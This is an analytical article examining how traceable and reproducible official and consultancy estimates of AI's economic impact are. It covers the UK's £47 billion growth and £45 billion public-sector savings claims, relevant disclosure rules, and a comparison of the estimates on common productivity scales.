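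The UK's £400 billion figure first appeared in Public First's report for Google, but naming the report does not show how to recalculate the figure from its inputs. At least two different calculations produce the £47 billion figure, but no known public document shows which one the government used, if either.

Six questions cover both steps.

1. Does the document that quotes the figure name its source?
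2. Has the estimator described the model?
3. Are the inputs listed, with their values?
4. Can outsiders get the data or the code?
5. Does the estimate come with a range?
6. Is the baseline clear?

| Figure | Source | Model | Inputs | Data or code | Range | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, £47 billion | Partly | Not found | Not found | Not found | Ceiling only | Not found |
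| Bellon and colleagues (IMF, 2026), 8% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Data named, code not found | Policy scenarios only | Yes |
| PwC, 14% | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| BCG, £400 billion to £1 trillion | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Productivity Commission, A$116 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Floor only | Yes |
| French AI commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Partly |
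| CBO, 0.1 points | Yes | Yes | Not found | Yes | Not for AI | Yes |
| OBR, 0.2 points | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The French row judges the version in Aghion and Bunel's later paper, which repeats the commission's comparison with earlier technologies.

The British government is marked "partly" for its source because the January 2025 press release credits the IMF without naming a document. Lord Livermore's written answer six months later, available on Parallel Parliament, also credits the IMF without naming a document.

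Readers can recalculate the Australian figure from its published inputs with a calculator, and can reproduce the French comparison with two subtractions. Reproducing a figure doesn't show that it is right, though. For example, the subtractions in the French comparison don't test whether AI resembles electricity.

An outsider can reproduce part of BCG's estimate. BCG gives an equation for its adoption curve, with a ceiling of 90.8% of firms, a steepness of 0.399 and a starting point of 8% in 2026. With those values the curve reaches 76% in 2036, as BCG reports. The data on exposure come from public sources. However, BCG's method note does not list the productivity gain it assumes for each sector, so an outsider can't check the final result and can only infer the average it requires. The productivity gain per user times exposure has to average about 2.5% across the economy in the lowest scenario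 and about 7% in the highest.

The IMF's 2026 model also passes a partial check. Bellon and colleagues report that specialists' pay rises from 30% of the cost of adopting AI to about 39% after five years and 46% after ten. Their published formula gives those shares if pay reaches 1.5 times its starting level after five years and twice that level after ten, as their other figures imply. The 8% output gain is much harder to verify because it depends on how firms in 100 sectors adopt AI and invest over ten years. A modeller could rebuild the model from the published description and the named survey data, but might make different choices and get a different answer.

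PwC's 14% figure is similarly hard to reproduce. PwC describes its model at length and tests several assumptions, but redoing the calculation would require the GTAP trade database, the full model and the scores for about 300 uses of AI.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes a lot of data and corrects it publicly. Between late February and late March 2026, it reposted its main report once and several data files, giving the reason each time. The data files show what follows from the growth forecast but not why AI contributes 0.1 points to it. In its January 2026 forecast, the CBO listed generative AI among the things supporting growth in 2027 and 2028 but didn't give a number for it. The CBO's published ranges cover the whole economy, so its estimate of a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9% doesn't show how uncertain it is about AI.

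The OBR does better on this point. It published a paper on its productivity forecast, with alternative scenarios, and a spreadsheet of the charts and tables. Readers can separate the 0.2 points attributed to AI from the rest of the forecast and compare them with the upper estimate of 0.8.

### Do disclosure rules cover a press release?

British guidance covers how officials calculate a figure and how ministers use it in public. None of it legally requires a minister to publish the calculation behind a figure like the £47 billion.

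*The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) is a guide for anyone who commissions, produces or checks government analysis. In it, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" means comply or explain, and "may" marks an option. All analysis *shall* be documented, even if the analyst is the only user, and someone independent of the analyst *shall* check it. Departments *should* publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year, and *may* publish the models themselves, with the data and assumptions.

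An official who worked out the £47 billion under these rules would have to keep a record of the calculation, but the Treasury would not have to release it. A short calculation based on somebody else's estimate may also not qualify for the yearly list, which covers models that influence major funding decisions or could cause serious damage if they were wrong. Departments can also leave out a model for commercial reasons or because a policy is still in development. The science department's newer model, which gives a central estimate of £120 billion in 2030, is more likely to qualify.

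A department remains accountable for analysis it commissions, but this rule does not cover the IMF's simulation or Public First's report because the British government commissioned neither. However, the Government Analysis Function advises that reusing existing work may require a new check that the method and assumptions suit the new purpose. Such a check would have shown that the IMF's economists built their simulation mainly to study inequality.

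The statistics code comes closer to covering a press release. The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0* (2025) includes standards for the public use of "statistics, data and wider analysis". The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) says these standards set expectations for press releases, speeches, policy documents and social media. The Authority applies them to ministers and special advisers as well as to analysts. In a one-page summary, the OSR (2025) tells ministers not to quote unpublished data and to avoid cherry-picking.

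Quoting only the top of the IMF's 0.9% to 1.5% range looks like cherry-picking, although a minister could reply that "up to" makes clear it is the top. The missing calculation behind the £47 billion is harder to defend. HM Treasury's *Budget 2025 Data Sources* (2025) explains that, under the standards, departments should also publish analysis separately from the policy statements that use it.

But these standards came out nine months after the press release, and they have little legal force over a growth estimate. The code has a statutory basis for official statistics, and producers of accredited official statistics have a legal duty to comply with it. HM Treasury does not class forecasts and economic estimates as official statistics, and says it applies the code to them voluntarily. The OSR also describes applying the code to other models and data as voluntary. DSIT, the science department,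 has published a commitment to the code's principles, but the commitment mainly covers its statistics.

The Treasury's list of Budget sources shows that a proper explanation can be short. It takes one brief paragraph to explain how officials estimated what slow productivity growth has cost Britain. They extended 2008 productivity at 2.1% a year and multiplied it by total hours worked to get a hypothetical GDP for 2024. They then divided by the population and compared the result with actual GDP per person. If the reconstruction of the £47 billion is right, one sentence would be enough to explain that figure. However, the list covers only the Budget document, not a press release about AI.

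American and Australian rules leave a similar gap. In 2002, under the Information Quality Act, the White House budget office asked federal agencies to make influential statistics reproducible by qualified outsiders. Its guidelines exempt press releases and do not apply to the CBO, which belongs to Congress. Australia's Charter of Budget Honesty Act of 1998 requires the government to publish the economic assumptions behind each budget and discuss how sensitive the estimates are to them, but it does not require a minister to do the same for a statement about AI.

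#### What questions in Parliament have revealed

Parliamentary questions have so far revealed the source of the £400 billion but not how the £47 billion was calculated. The Treasury has also relied on different authorities for different questions. Two weeks after Livermore cited the IMF in July 2025, an MP asked whether the Treasury's long-term fiscal modelling included AI. The Treasury minister Emma Reynolds replied in *Fiscal Policy* (2025) that assessing the fiscal outlook was the OBR's responsibility. The OBR's central figure for AI, published that November, is less than a seventh of the one Livermore quoted.

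OSR's *Intelligent transparency* page lists a March 2026 letter to 10 Downing Street about a review of "intelligent transparency", the regulator's term for being open about the figures used in public statements. OSR does not appear to have published a letter about AI growth figures. Anyone could ask the Treasury for the £47 billion calculation under the Freedom of Information Act, but the Treasury could refuse if an exemption applied.

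### The £45 billion of public-sector savings

Ministers also quote savings inside government of up to £45 billion a year. This figure measures potential gains in public services and is easy to confuse with the £47 billion, which measures growth in the whole economy.

The £45 billion also covers more than AI. *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (Connected by Data, 2025) notes that the government's *State of Digital Government Review* gives the figure as the potential benefit of digitisation in general and cites no source for it. Connected by Data had heard that the total consisted of £36 billion from workforce productivity, £6 billion from reducing fraud and £4 billion from changing services, which add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding.

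The government has not always distinguished AI from digitisation. In *Public Sector*, Baroness Lloyd (2026) answered a May 2026 parliamentary question about how AI adoption would affect public-sector efficiency. Replying for the science department, she cited the £45 billion, including up to £36 billion from "simplifying and automating delivery". She gave the review as her source, so the figure can be traced that far, but the review's own source is still missing.

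The public sector accounts for about 20% of British GDP, or roughly £600 billion, so £45 billion would be a saving of about 7.5%. Adding that saving to the £47 billion would count some gains twice, because the IMF's simulation already covers public-sector workers.

#### The call for better evidence

In May 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published *Measuring up: Evaluating claims about AI and productivity in the UK public sector*, with Sumedha Deshmukh as lead author. The briefing warns that a single estimate can contribute to decisions to spend billions and reshape plans for thousands of civil servants (Markson, 2026, *Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'*).

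*Measuring up* (Parker, 2026), by an associate director of the institute, describes the main weaknesses of the research. Studies rarely include the lifetime cost of the technology, and few follow a pilot long enough to see whether its benefits last. Some researchers use AI to judge which tasks AI can do, often without asking the people who do those tasks. AI companies also shape much of the research.

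Some surveys ask staff how much time AI saved them but don't let them answer that AI made their work take longer. Suppose AI saves half the staff 20 minutes a day and slows the other half down by 20 minutes. The true average saving is zero, but if the lowest possible answer is "no time saved", the survey will show an average saving of 10 minutes a day.

This kind of error could spread because civil servants now have tools that automate the same estimation methods. Markson reports that, according to the briefing, these tools have amplified the influence of single studies.

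Not all the weaknesses make savings look too large. In the institute's small study of AI transcription in social work, staff thought less paperwork could leave more time for the people they help. A study that counts only minutes or money would miss that benefit. But some managers implied they might use the time to give each social worker more cases. Parker points out that this could raise output at first but reduce it later if stress drives people out of the profession.

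The institute recommends reporting ranges, checking staff estimates against observed output, and having workers review predictions about which tasks AI can take over. It does not criticise particular studies or offer a replacement for the £45 billion figure, so its findings give reason to doubt the figure's precision but do not prove that it is too high. The government has started to respond to the lack of evidence by planning an AI Economics Institute, modelled on the AI Security Institute. Parker welcomes the plan.

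### Official and academic estimates on one scale

Putting the estimates on one scale takes four conversions.

- **Yearly rate to ten-year level.** Compound the rate. Growth of 0.8 points a year becomes 1.008¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 8.3%. In the other direction, the IMF's 7.96% becomes 1.0796^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 0.77% a year.
- **TFP to labour productivity.** Divide by labour's share of income, normally two-thirds. Aghion and Bunel's 6.8% becomes 6.8 ÷ 0.667 ≈ 10.2%.
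- **Labour productivity to TFP.** Multiply by labour's share. The OECD's 1.3 points become 1.3 × 0.667 ≈ 0.87. BCG used a share of 57%, so its 0.8 points become 0.8 × 0.57 ≈ 0.46.
- **One sector to the whole economy.** Multiply by the sector's share. The CBO's 1% gain in nonfarm business TFP becomes 1 × 0.75 = 0.75%.

Italics in the table mark figures converted between TFP and labour productivity. The other figures are the estimators' own results, adjusted only to convert between yearly and ten-year terms and to apply the CBO's sector adjustment. The last column shows the labour productivity gain divided by the TFP gain.

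| Estimate | TFP, points a year | TFP after ten years | Labour productivity, points a year | Labour productivity after ten years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US | 0.07 | 0.66% | *0.1* | *1.0%* | 1.5 |
| CBO, US | 0.07 | 0.75% | 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.3 |
| Bellon and colleagues (IMF, 2026), UK | 0.14 | 1.4% | 0.8 | 8.0% | 5.7 |
| BCG, UK | *0.17–0.46* | *1.7–4.7%* | 0.3–0.8 | 3.0–8.3% | 1.75 |
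| Productivity Commission, Australia | 0.23 | 2.3% | 0.4 | 4.3% | 1.9 |
| OECD, UK | *0.27–0.87* | *2.7–9.0%* | 0.4–1.3 | 4.1–13.8% | 1.5 |
| IMF, 2024 upper scenario, UK | 0.4 | 4% | 1.5 | 16% | 4 |
| Comparison with earlier technologies (French method) | *0.5–0.9* | *5.5–9.0%* | 0.8–1.3 | 8.3–13.8% | 1.5 |
| Aghion and Bunel's formula, US | 0.7 | 6.8% | *1.0* | *10.2%* | 1.5 |

For the CBO and the IMF, the labour productivity columns show the gain in output, which equals the gain in labour productivity only if AI leaves employment unchanged.

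The estimates rank differently on TFP than on labour productivity, so calling one more optimistic than another means little unless both use the same measure. The Productivity Commission expects a larger TFP gain than the IMF's 2026 model, but only about half the labour productivity gain. The IMF's TFP gain is about twice Acemoglu's, while its labour productivity gain is eight times as large. The IMF's ratios of labour productivity gain to TFP gain are much higher than the others because its models also include a shift of work from people to capital.

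#### Pairs that remain incomparable

The OBR's 0.2 percentage points can't be compounded over ten years as the CBO's 0.1 can, because the OBR's forecast covers only five years and the effect builds up gradually over that time.

The MIT Stone Center spreads the TFP gains in Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios over six years and gets 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. It warns that these rates do not apply after the six years end, so compounding them over ten years to compare them with the ten-year estimates would be wrong.

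Their output figures are not labour productivity figures either, because some people lose their jobs. In the extreme scenario, output is 32% higher and unemployment is 11.9%. If unemployment would otherwise have been 4% and the labour force stayed the same size, output per worker would be about 44% higher.

**PwC and everyone else.** Even without the gains from better products, PwC's estimate covers the whole world and a different period.

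Even in the same units, the figures rest on different assumptions. The CBO's figure is a forecast under current law, while the IMF figure from Bellon and colleagues is a conditional estimate that assumes Britain has already fixed its wider economic problems. A fair comparison would need an IMF estimate for a Britain that still has those problems, or a CBO estimate for a United States that has removed its own barriers to AI.

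The £47 billion is comparable to the IMF's 2024 upper scenario if the reconstruction is right, but to BCG's lowest scenario if it is the average annual gain, as most readers would assume. Determining which is correct would require the government's own calculation.
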